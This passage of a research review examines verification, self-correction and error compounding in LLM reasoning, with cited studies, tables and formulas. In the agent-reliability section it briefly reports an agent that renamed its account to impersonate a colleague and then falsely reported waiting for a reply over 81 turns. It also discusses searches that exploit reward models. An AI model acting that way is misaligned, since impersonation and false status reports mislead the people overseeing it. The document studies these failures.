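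DeepSeek's failure with tree search does not rule out the method, and DeepSeek writes that it could complement R1's long reasoning at test time. *DeepSearch* (2025) brought Monte Carlo tree search back into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each move in the tree is a passage of up to 256 tokens, so a path of 16,384 tokens takes about 64 moves. Longer passages made the tree narrower and correct solutions harder to find.

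### Constraints and lookahead in chess

*Reasoning is not search*, a forum post written while Q* was still a rumour, questions whether tree search is a good model of reasoning. Its author gives an example from one of his own chess games. He wanted to move a rook and open a line for his bishop, but most rook moves let White check with the queen on h3 and then close off the attack by moving a bishop to g3. Only three rook moves avoided this, and he chose one of them. He continued this way until checkmate, working out what each move had to achieve and then looking for one that did. He argues that human reasoning mostly works by adding constraints until there is little left to search.

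A commenter objected that alpha-beta pruning also cuts most of the tree if the program tries good moves first. The author replied that this pruning works the same way in every position, whereas people use structure specific to the problem and so examine far fewer positions.

He is right that people examine far fewer positions, but his example still involves search. To see that a rook move fails, he has to consider the move, the queen's check, his reply and the bishop's move to g3, a line four plies deep. That line gives him the constraint that lets him reject several moves at once.

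The Sudoku program that produced Qin and colleagues' training data combines the two in a similar way. It first applies seven strategies that people use to rule out digits. When these are not enough, it guesses a digit and backtracks if the guess fails. Their direct-solution model for Countdown comes closer to what the post describes, because it usually found a solution in a few samples without writing out alternatives. It still needed an exact check to identify the sample that worked.

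## What a ground-truth check is and when a model has one

For Countdown and the 24 puzzle, a few lines of code can check whether an answer is right. Most questions people ask a model have no such test. Others have a test that is usually right, and its error rate limits what a longer search can achieve.

A ground-truth check is a procedure whose verdict depends on whether the work is correct, regardless of the model's confidence in it. Few checks meet this standard completely. A check can accept wrong work or reject correct work, and in a long search wrong acceptances usually do more harm. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a program that rejects a correct solution can keep sampling until another one passes, whereas accepting a wrong solution ends the search.

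### Kinds of check

| Check | Can wrongly accept | Can wrongly reject | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier (game rules, proof checker, arithmetic) | Nothing, if the formal problem matches the real one | Correct work that it cannot read or finish checking | Yes | If the problem is formal and the model has the tool |
| Unit tests for a program | Bugs that no test triggers | Correct programs, if a test demands more than the task does | Yes | Often |
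| Answer key | A right answer from wrong steps | A right answer in an unexpected form | Yes | No |
| Learned reward model | Errors that resemble good work | Correct work unlike its training examples | Often | Sometimes |
| Agreement between samples | An error that most samples share | A correct answer that few samples reach | Sometimes | Yes, for the price of extra samples |
| Self-check | Errors the model cannot recognise | Correct answers the model doubts | Sometimes | Always |

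Exact verifiers are rare outside formal problems. Stroebl and colleagues surveyed 20 papers that used a verifier. Eight used an exact one, and in all eight it was a proof checker. An answer key is exact about the answer but doesn't check the steps, so the trace for 7 × 26 with two cancelling mistakes received full credit.

A learned reward model is a network trained to estimate whether a solution, or a step in one, is correct. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists known weaknesses of these models: their confidence can fail to match their accuracy, they may transfer poorly to new subjects, and a search that pushes hard for high scores will find wrong solutions that score well.

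Checking whether samples agree requires no extra model, but it only measures how consistently the model gives an answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a majority vote over answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct levels off near 43% on MATH, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample reaches 98%.

The last two columns matter as much as the error rates, because a model trained with an automatic check in RLVR usually has only its self-check once it is deployed.

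### Four cases

The rules of chess determine whether a move is legal, but not whether it is good. AlphaZero had the rules during both training and play, and still needed learned estimates of how good each position was. A language model that analyzes a game in text without a chess program lacks even the legality check, because it must track the board itself.

If Lean accepts a proof written in its formal language, the formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a bug in Lean. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, if a theorem's conditions accidentally contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, so Lean will correctly accept a proof that tells us nothing useful about the intended theorem. The check works equally well in training and in use, but only for proofs written in Lean, not in English.

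A program that passes its tests has been shown to work only on the cases the tests cover. For example, if a function should sort a list and none of the test lists has repeated elements, a function that sorts correctly but drops duplicates will pass every test. Tests are available during training and often when the model is in use.

Suppose a city asks a model whether to charge drivers for entering the centre. A tool can check the arithmetic in the revenue estimate, and a person can check that the cited studies exist. Whether the charge is a good idea depends on effects that take years to appear, on what would have happened without it, and on how much weight to give the people who pay. During training, the reward has to come from human raters or a model that imitates them, so it measures whether the recommendation looks good to them. In use, agreement among ten samples shows that the model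 gives the same answer consistently, but it would also do so if the answer were a common mistake.

### What an imperfect check does to a long search

Suppose a check accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 20% of a model's attempts are correct, 100 attempts contain 20 correct answers and 80 wrong ones. The check accepts 18 of the correct answers and 16 of the wrong ones, so 18 of the 34 accepted answers, or 53%, are correct. On a harder problem, where only 2% of attempts are correct, 1,000 attempts contain 20 correct answers and 980 wrong ones. The check accepts 18 of the correct answers and 196 of the wrong ones, so only 8% of the accepted answers are correct. The percentage falls because the harder problem produces many more wrong answers for every correct one, even though the check is just as accurate on each kind of answer.

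Iyengar gives an exact formula for what happens as the search grows. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, τ the share of correct answers that the check accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the program makes N independent attempts, picks at random among the accepted ones and submits nothing when there are none, it submits a correct answer with probability

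S = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so S approaches but cannot exceed a/s, which is the 53% or 8% from the example.

| Problem | Attempts | At least one attempt correct | Submits a correct answer | Submits a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of attempts correct | 1 | 20.0% | 18.0% | 16.0% |
| 20% of attempts correct | 10 | 89.3% | 52.1% | 46.3% |
| 20% of attempts correct | 100 | 100.0% | 52.9% | 47.1% |
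| 2% of attempts correct | 1 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 19.6% |
| 2% of attempts correct | 10 | 18.3% | 7.7% | 83.3% |
| 2% of attempts correct | 100 | 86.7% | 8.4% | 91.6% |

On the hard problem, searching a hundred times longer mostly replaces "no answer" with a wrong answer that passed the check. For even half of the accepted answers to be correct, the check would have to accept fewer than 2% of wrong answers. Hard problems, where a long search looks most attractive, therefore need a much stricter check than easy ones.

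If wrong answers are penalized, it is best to stop after a certain number of attempts. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and submitting nothing scores 0. Half of the problems are easy, with 80% of attempts correct, and half are hard, with 2% correct. With the same check, the average score is 0.25 after one attempt, 0.26 after two, 0.23 after three and 0.07 after ten. The score falls because the easy problems are answered almost immediately, and after that nearly every answer the check accepts is a wrong answer to a hard problem.

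Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real programs. For each task in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they had models write 200 programs. They submitted the first one that passed the original tests and graded it with a much larger hidden set. The best number of attempts was often below 10. When a faulty program did more harm than a working one did good, the best number could be zero. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often, so some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many programs they wrote.

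Repeating a weak check often doesn't fix it, because the same plausible mistake tends to pass every time. If the errors were independent, requiring three acceptances in a row would raise the 8% on the hard problem to 65%. But in Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on a set of 500 MATH problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote among judges can also lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. In a long search, this happens if the vote multiplies wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. It did so on those problems, but not on a set of hard science questions.

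### Whether checking is easier than solving

Many people expect a model to supervise itself because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this idea to psychology, where people recognise things they cannot recall, and to computer science, where some problems seem hard to solve but their solutions are quick to verify. A hard Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated digits in the 27 rows, columns and boxes. The difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it finds them is called the generation-verification gap.

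To get from this asymmetry to a model that can supervise itself takes four premises:

- Testing an answer takes less work than finding it.
- The model has the knowledge that the test requires.
- The model carries out the test reliably.
- The mistakes it makes in testing are not mostly the same ones it makes in solving.

All four can hold for a small puzzle or a sum. Theory also suggests that a model can learn to check answers without learning to find them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studies reward models that score an answer using the probabilities a language model assigns to it. It proves that such a model can learn to score correct answers above wrong ones while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor. If that chance starts near zero, it can stay near zero. The paper's example is a round trip through a graph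 that visits every node exactly once, which is hard to find but easy to confirm.

For other questions, checking an answer takes little less work than finding it. To confirm that a chess move is the best one, a program has to examine the alternatives, as it would to find the move. Confirming that 1, 1, 1 and 1 cannot make 24 also requires going through all the possibilities.

Missing knowledge is a more serious obstacle because it can spoil both the solution and the check. A model that wrongly believes a drug is safe during pregnancy will rely on that belief both when it recommends the drug and when it reviews the recommendation. It can redo a calculation, but it has no second source for the fact. The evidence on facts is mixed, though. *The Future of Facts* cites earlier work that found no gap for Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, but disputes that this shows there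 is no gap for facts in general. It also cites research in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

Whether a model checks answers reliably is an empirical question. Complexity theory compares the best possible procedures for solving and checking, which may not be the ones a given model has learned. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* goes further, arguing that if a model works by approximate retrieval, the difficulty of a problem should hardly affect how well the model solves it or checks answers to it.

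### The early experiments on self-correction

The first systematic tests gave evidence against the optimistic view. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again. Earlier papers had reported large gains from this procedure, but some had used the correct answer to decide when to stop. The table shows accuracy in percent with and without that help. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

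| Model and test | First answer | After two unaided reviews | With the true answer deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Accuracy in the last column could hardly have fallen, because the procedure never changed an answer that was already right. In a multiple-choice test, being told that an answer is wrong also rules out one of the options. Without the true answer, the models had to decide whether to change anything, and on GSM8K GPT-3.5 turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse. The prompt probably caused part of the large drop on CommonSenseQA, since a request to find problems suggests that there are some. But GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also lost accuracy under each of the three review prompts that Huang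 and colleagues tried.

Results were no better on Sudoku-like tasks, where checking is easy. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) used graph colouring, in which the solver gives each node a colour so that no two connected nodes match. Checking a colouring only requires comparing the two ends of every edge. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them, so the asymmetry that complexity theory describes between the two tasks did not show up in the model.

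*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* extended the test to the 24 puzzle and to planning, with up to 15 rounds of criticism. On almost all of the tasks, GPT-4's accuracy fell when it judged its own answers, largely because it rejected correct ones. Its accuracy rose substantially when an exact program judged them instead. The program helped mainly by providing a reliable signal to stop, which GPT-4 had lacked. The program's explanations contributed little, since most of the gain remained when the researchers repeated the original prompt until an answer passed.

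These experiments don't measure current systems, because they used models that had not been trained to reason at length. Even models without that training may be better at correcting themselves in the middle of a solution. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the chains of thought of a range of open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them before finishing, sometimes without comment. However, planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, because they probably clash with what the model would otherwise write.

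### Inserting the correct solution

If recognising a solution were much easier than finding one, a model should adopt a correct solution when it comes across one in its own trace. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, tested this on problems from the 2024 AIME. They used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. They split each trace wherever the model had written "Wait" or "Alternatively". At each split, they inserted the full correct solution, including the reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

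The models often wrote thousands more tokens, questioned the solution and sometimes ended on a wrong answer. On the last problem of the second paper, no model reached the correct answer, 315, with any confidence. One accepted it nearly 3,000 tokens after the insertion, citing a lack of time. The researchers saw only two cases in which a model accepted the solution consistently and with little further text from some point in the trace onward.

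Some of this behaviour is reasonable. The inserted text began with "Alternatively", just like the model's own failed attempts, and a careful solver should test a new idea before trusting it, so extra tokens alone are not a sign of failure. Discarding the solution is a failure, and this happened in some cases. However, Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues report only individual cases and token counts, not how often the models adopted the solution overall. Their models were also small or distilled. The experiment shows that a model can fail to recognise a complete solution in its context, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in stronger models.

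### Current measurements of self-checking

Researchers now often read a model's self-check directly from its probabilities. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes one way to do this. After the model has answered, a prompt asks it whether the answer is correct, True or False, and the researchers compute

confidence = σ(ℓ_True − ℓ_False)

where each ℓ is the score that the model gives to that word as the next token, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A difference of 2, for example, gives a confidence of 88%. This is a precise measurement of the model's belief, and how well the belief tracks the truth has to be measured separately.

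A model might accept a wrong answer because it is lenient in general or because the error is its own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these explanations for questions about medical images. Six models each judged their own wrong answers and those of the others, and the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was the model's own.

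Suppose a judge accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers and 90% of correct ones. If its odds of accepting its own wrong answers are 2.32 times as high, it accepts 37% of them, and if the odds are 8.53 times as high, it accepts 68%. When 20% of the attempts are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct drops from 53% to 38% in the first case and 25% in the second, which is barely better than the 20% expected from picking an answer at random. Medical images are a demanding test because many errors come from misreading the picture, and the same model may misread it again on a second look. The odds may be lower in arithmetic, where a model can redo the calculation another way.

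### Checking steps while the model writes

An outside program can sometimes check part of a trace even when nothing can check the final answer. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) does this for algebra. While the model writes, a program picks out each completed equation and evaluates both sides numerically, substituting sample values for any variables. This takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and doesn't interrupt the model. If the two sides differ, the program deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty line, adds a short note that the line is wrong, with the two values, and leaves the model to fix it.

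They tested three open-weight models on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, running each problem five times with the checks and five times without. The table gives percentages of all answers.

| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Answers interrupted at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4 | 68.0 | 53.1 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2 | 48.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4 | 24.8 | 21.8 |

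The models wrote only 6% to 7% more tokens. The gain came from answers in which the program found a fault. Accuracy on those answers rose by 6 to 10 points, and accuracy on the rest did not change measurably. Depending on the model, the program found a fault in 22% to 72% of the answers that were wrong without checks. When it did, the model reached the right answer in 21% to 51% of cases, so knowing where a mistake lies is often not enough to fix it.

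The program also interrupts many answers that would have been right. Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of its answers wrong without checks, but the program flagged about 53%, so at least 15 in every 100 answers contained a flagged line and still came out right. In some of these, the model may have corrected itself; in others, the program may have rejected a valid line because it checks each equation in isolation, without the assumptions the problem allows.

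*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends step checking to arguments in ordinary language. For each step, the model states the premises it uses, the background assumptions it adds and its conclusion. A language model translates the step into formal logic, and a solver checks whether the premises contradict the negation of the conclusion. If they do, the conclusion follows. Each step's score combines the solver's result with a check that the premises are faithful to the problem. If the score is too low, the program returns to the last accepted step, tells the model what failed and has it try again.

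In a test of seven models on eight sets of reasoning problems, final accuracy rose in 29 of the 56 combinations, fell in 18 and stayed the same in 9. One of the largest gains was GPT-4o-mini's rise from 54.3% to 79.9% on ProofWriter, a set of deductions from stated facts and rules. The same model fell from 61.9% to 54.6% on LogiQA, a reading-comprehension test. The share of steps that pass the solver improved much more consistently, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the method keeps steps for passing the solver.

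The solver is exact, but the language model's translation is not, so the solver will accept a faulty step if the model translates it into a valid formula. It's also unclear how much the solver's verdict contributes to the right answers. On a set of tax-law questions, GPT-4o-mini gained 12.9 points when the score combined the solver's verdict with a check on premises, and 10.7 with the premise check alone. Llama-3.1-8B gained 10.7 points with both and 11.0 with the premise check alone.

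Even a perfect check of each step would miss some errors. If a model misreads 7 × 26 as 7 × 62 and writes 7 × 62 = 434, every equation in the trace will be true. Fadeeva and colleagues observe that a model can also score well for correctness by restating the problem or listing its conditions, without getting any closer to a solution. Their method therefore combines the correctness score with a learned estimate of whether the solution so far is likely to end in the right answer. That estimate serves as a value function, but it reintroduces the errors of a learned judge.

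The step that fails a check may not be the one that caused the error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the step where an error begins from the step where it first becomes visible in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. For example, a model might assume without justification that a triangle has a right angle, then calculate correctly for a page until two lengths are inconsistent. A program that checks each step against the ones before it will flag the inconsistency, and if the model redoes only that line, the false assumption stays in the trace.

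## How reasoning drifts when nothing outside it signals an error

If a model gets no outside signal that a line is wrong, the error stays in the trace until the model detects it. Researchers use "drift" for several different problems, and people often use evidence about one to argue about another. Step errors can compound, as when a model calculating 7 × 26 writes 7 × 20 = 130 and uses that result in the remaining lines. A model can also abandon a correct answer, for example by reaching 182, then rechecking the calculation and changing the answer to 172. Answers can also vary between runs, so that ten runs on the same question give five different answers.

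### The compounding argument

The best-known argument that long outputs must fail comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that every token has some probability of taking the text outside the set of reasonable answers. If that probability is always e and errors are independent, a text of T tokens stays inside the set with probability

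(1 − e)^T

With e = 1%, a text of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of staying correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has a 0.004% chance. The same formula applies if T counts reasoning steps. LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption", but he kept his conclusion. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he repeated in September 2025 that models that generate text this way are "doomed".

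Fridman asked whether a model might return to the truth after an error because the truth is well represented in its training data. LeCun replied that developers can train a model on the questions most people ask, but that there are far too many other prompts to cover. His reply gives a reason to expect errors on unusual questions, even in short answers, but it doesn't show that errors accumulate with length.

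The formula can also support optimism. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses it to find the number of steps H that a model completes with probability s, if each step succeeds with probability p:

H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step task, so a gain of less than one percentage point in step accuracy allows tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

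Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra of the argument that errors compound exponentially, and lists three premises behind it: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. A participant in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* also questions what counts as an error, objecting that a text can leave the training distribution and still be coherent and true.

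The error rate is not constant across tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens. This counters the prediction of exponential decay only if longer texts contain few additional key tokens. If 10 of 100 tokens each fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail, the average error rate is still 1%, and the text has no errors 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time, slightly less than the 37% expected if every token failed 1% of the time. A text of 1,000 tokens with the same 10 key ones would still have no errors 35% of the time.

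Other work assumes that the error rate rises with length. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) sets the probability of an error at step l to 1 − λe^(−l), where λ is a constant and e here is the base of natural logarithms, so the chance of a correct step falls by 63% with each step. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found a similarly steep decline, but only in models that do not reason at length. The task was to decide whether a chain of stated equivalences connects two items. Those models' error rate rose from about 4% for one link to 58% for two and 85% for three. The error rate of reasoning models also grew with the number of links but stayed below 1%.

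Errors are also not independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that models tracking a changing state made a mistake 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a wrong one. It points out that this difference doesn't weaken the compounding argument, because the chance of finishing without any error depends only on the error rate after correct steps. At a constant 3.1%, a model would complete 100 steps without a mistake only 4% of the time.

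*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a stronger dependence, in which every earlier error raises the later error rates. The rate at step t is then roughly

q(1 + c)^(t−1)

where q is the rate with a clean history and c is the strength of the effect. With q = 1% and c = 2%, the error rate would reach 7% by step 100. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not estimate c.

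### What recovery changes

Dropping the last premise changes the conclusion. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a model that is on track makes an error with probability e, and one that is off track recovers with probability r. If a is the probability of being on track, then

aₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)aₜ + r(1 − aₜ)

and a settles at r / (e + r). With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 5%, that is 5/6, or 83%. The table gives the probability of being on track, in percent, for an error rate of 1%.

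| Recovery per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 36.6 | 0.004 |
| 0.1% | 90.5 | 39.2 | 9.1 |
| 1% | 90.9 | 56.6 | 50.0 |
| 5% | 92.3 | 83.4 | 83.3 |

After ten steps the four cases are almost the same, so short tests can't settle the dispute. In the long run, how often a model is on track depends only on the ratio of its recovery rate to its error rate. To stay on track at least 90% of the time, its recovery rate must be at least nine times its error rate. Lu and colleagues' formula for wandering exploration also leaves out recovery, since a branch the model overlooks stays lost.

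The two-state model assumes that every error is reversible, which is reasonable for a calculation but not for an agent that acts in the world. Suppose a reasoning model that is off track has a 0.1% chance per step of doing something it cannot undo, such as sending a payment. Its chance of success then falls towards zero again, but it halves about every 4,200 steps instead of every 69.

The disagreement is therefore about how often models recover when only their self-checks can alert them. Miranda reports no measurements. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often a trace reached the right answer despite at least one detected failure. On a set of visual puzzles, reasoning models did so 23.0% of the time and ordinary chat models 8.4%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, reasoning models recovered 40.8% of the time. On a more mixed benchmark, the two kinds of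 model recovered about equally often. When a trace contained no detected failure, both were right 96% to 99% of the time. These are rates per trace, so they can't be used in the formula, but they rule out a recovery rate of zero.

Recovering from a bad start seems harder. *Re²* (2026) cut traces off at various points and had the model continue from there. The further a model had followed a wrong line of reasoning, the more its accuracy dropped compared with starting over, and it rarely recovered.

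The most discouraging figures come from agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe one that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. They also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. The sample shows that agents often don't use available evidence, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover, because it includes only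 failed runs.

### Whether errors cause more errors

An error might also make later errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tests this with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more words and has to add their numbers to a running total. When Qwen3-32B had to answer directly, it was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake.

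A constant error rate would produce some decline, but accuracy on individual turns also fell. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The context might have become too long, or the model might have been imitating its earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

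With a correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100, so length alone did not hurt their accuracy. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell, and larger models were no less affected. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues the pattern when its history is full of mistakes. Prompting for a chain of thought or a check of each answer did not fully remove the effect.

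Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, the planted errors were in answers from earlier turns. The thinking from those turns was no longer in the context, and the models did not refer back to their old answers when they worked on a new turn. Removing the old history also reduced self-conditioning in models without thinking. These results therefore do not show whether a mistake in the middle of one long trace makes further mistakes in that trace more likely, which is what matters for a model thinking alone.

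A second test measured how many additions a model could perform within one turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. Under the compounding formula, an error rate of 1% per step would allow only 22. GPT-5's error rate must have been about 1 in 10,000 per step if it never corrected itself, and could have been higher if it did. The test checks only final totals, so we can't tell whether it corrected itself. The additions can also be done in any order and partly in parallel, which makes the task easier than a proof of the same length.

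Even so, the GPT-5 result is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the pessimistic view. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, which shares its main title with the paper on state tracking, Guo (2026) claims to prove that accuracy collapses beyond a number of reasoning steps that depends only on a model's layers and width. Guo estimates this limit at 19 to 31 steps for twelve architectures and argues that training cannot change it. Fine-tuning on traces of ideal length recovered less than four percentage points. The limit may hold for some tasks, but a general limit of 31 steps would rule out a correct sum of 2,176 numbers.

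A model can keep a correct record of a problem's conditions and still ignore it when answering. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, gave models scheduling, seating and logic problems that added conditions over four to ten turns. GPT-OSS-120B answered 93% of first turns correctly and 40% of tenth turns, partly because later answers had to satisfy more conditions. A solver checked each answer and gave the model feedback. In 98% to 100% of the remaining errors, the recorded conditions were consistent with each other but the answer violated them. Kawada also calls this drift.

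### Whether a model loses a correct answer

A reasoning model can reach the right answer and then talk itself out of it. To measure this, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, distinguish two probabilities at each point in a trace. The commitment, π, is the probability that the answer the model would give if it stopped now is correct. The verdict, Φ, is the probability that its final answer will be correct if it continues. Drift, b, is the expected change in the commitment over the next step. Because the two probabilities coincide when the trace ends,

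Φₜ − πₜ = E[bₜ + bₜ₊₁ + …]

where E is the expected value given everything the model has written so far. The gap between verdict and commitment is therefore what the model can expect to gain by continuing, or to lose if the gap is negative.

Some methods decide when to stop a model by predicting whether its trace will end correctly. But the right decision also depends on how likely an immediate answer is to be correct. Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but an immediate answer would be right 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. The model should stop in the first case and continue in the second, even though the prediction is the same for both. Tracking the prediction over time doesn't help, because an accurate forecast already includes any expected loss. A forecaster who expects the figure to drop from 50% to 40% should already put it at 40%.

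Zhou and colleagues measured both quantities on MATH-500, mainly with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Every 512 tokens, they copied the reasoning trace, ended the thinking in the copy and made the model answer immediately, while the original trace continued. For each trace that gave a correct answer within 2,048 tokens, they selected the point where it first did so, whether or not the trace later ended correctly. This gave 379 points, and they had the model continue four more times from each.

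Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the 379 points tested. At the 12 points where the original trace ended wrongly, new continuations kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% at the others. The losses therefore come mostly from particular problems on which this model is unreliable. In a repeat with eight traces per problem, ten of the 367 problems produced 40% of the traces that lost an early correct answer. Some of these early answers may also have been lucky guesses rather than conclusions that the model later abandoned.

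Zhou and colleagues tried to make the model abandon correct answers by inserting a sentence at 90 points in its reasoning. The sentence claimed that an error had been found and gave a wrong answer as the correct one. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right 32.2% of the time and usually repeated the wrong answer. When it could continue reasoning, it ended on the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. The model recovered from the error with no outside signal, but the work that had led to the right answer was still in the trace, which may have made the error easier to catch.

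### Why accuracy curves fall

Published curves often show accuracy falling as reasoning gets longer, even though models rarely lose correct answers. This can happen because many of these curves average only over the traces still running at each length. Suppose a model is working on four problems and has the right answer to three. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the traces still running drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

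Zhou and colleagues split the change in such a curve into two parts, the change in answers among traces that keep running and the effect of other traces finishing. The table gives both parts in percentage points for the change between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens on MATH-500. The 7-billion-parameter model was given only the harder problems.

| Model | Accuracy among running traces | Answers in the same traces | Effect of traces finishing |
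|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In all six models, the traces that kept running improved. The curves fell because traces on easy problems tend to finish early with correct answers, leaving the harder problems. The evidence is less certain for longer traces. Between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's running traces gained 7.9 points, but the confidence interval ran from −4.4 to +21.8. All the experiments used mathematics problems and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they can't establish how often the strongest current models lose a correct answer, or what happens in subjects where rechecking work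 reveals less than it does in a calculation.

### Scatter between runs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study how much a model's answers vary when it attempts the same question many times. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. Their method splits a model's error into two parts:

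error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much individual runs differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a programming task has two unit tests. One model always passes the first and always fails the second. Another passes each test in half of its runs. If a failed test counts as an error of 1, both models have the same total error. For a test that a model passes with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The first model's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0%. The second model has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25 on each test, so its error-incoherence is 50%.

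Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models. The tests included hard science questions, general knowledge and SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks in real software projects. Error-incoherence rose with the average length of the models' reasoning on a question. Difficulty could explain this, since models write more on hard questions, so the researchers also split each question's samples at the median length. On the science questions and SWE-bench, the longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

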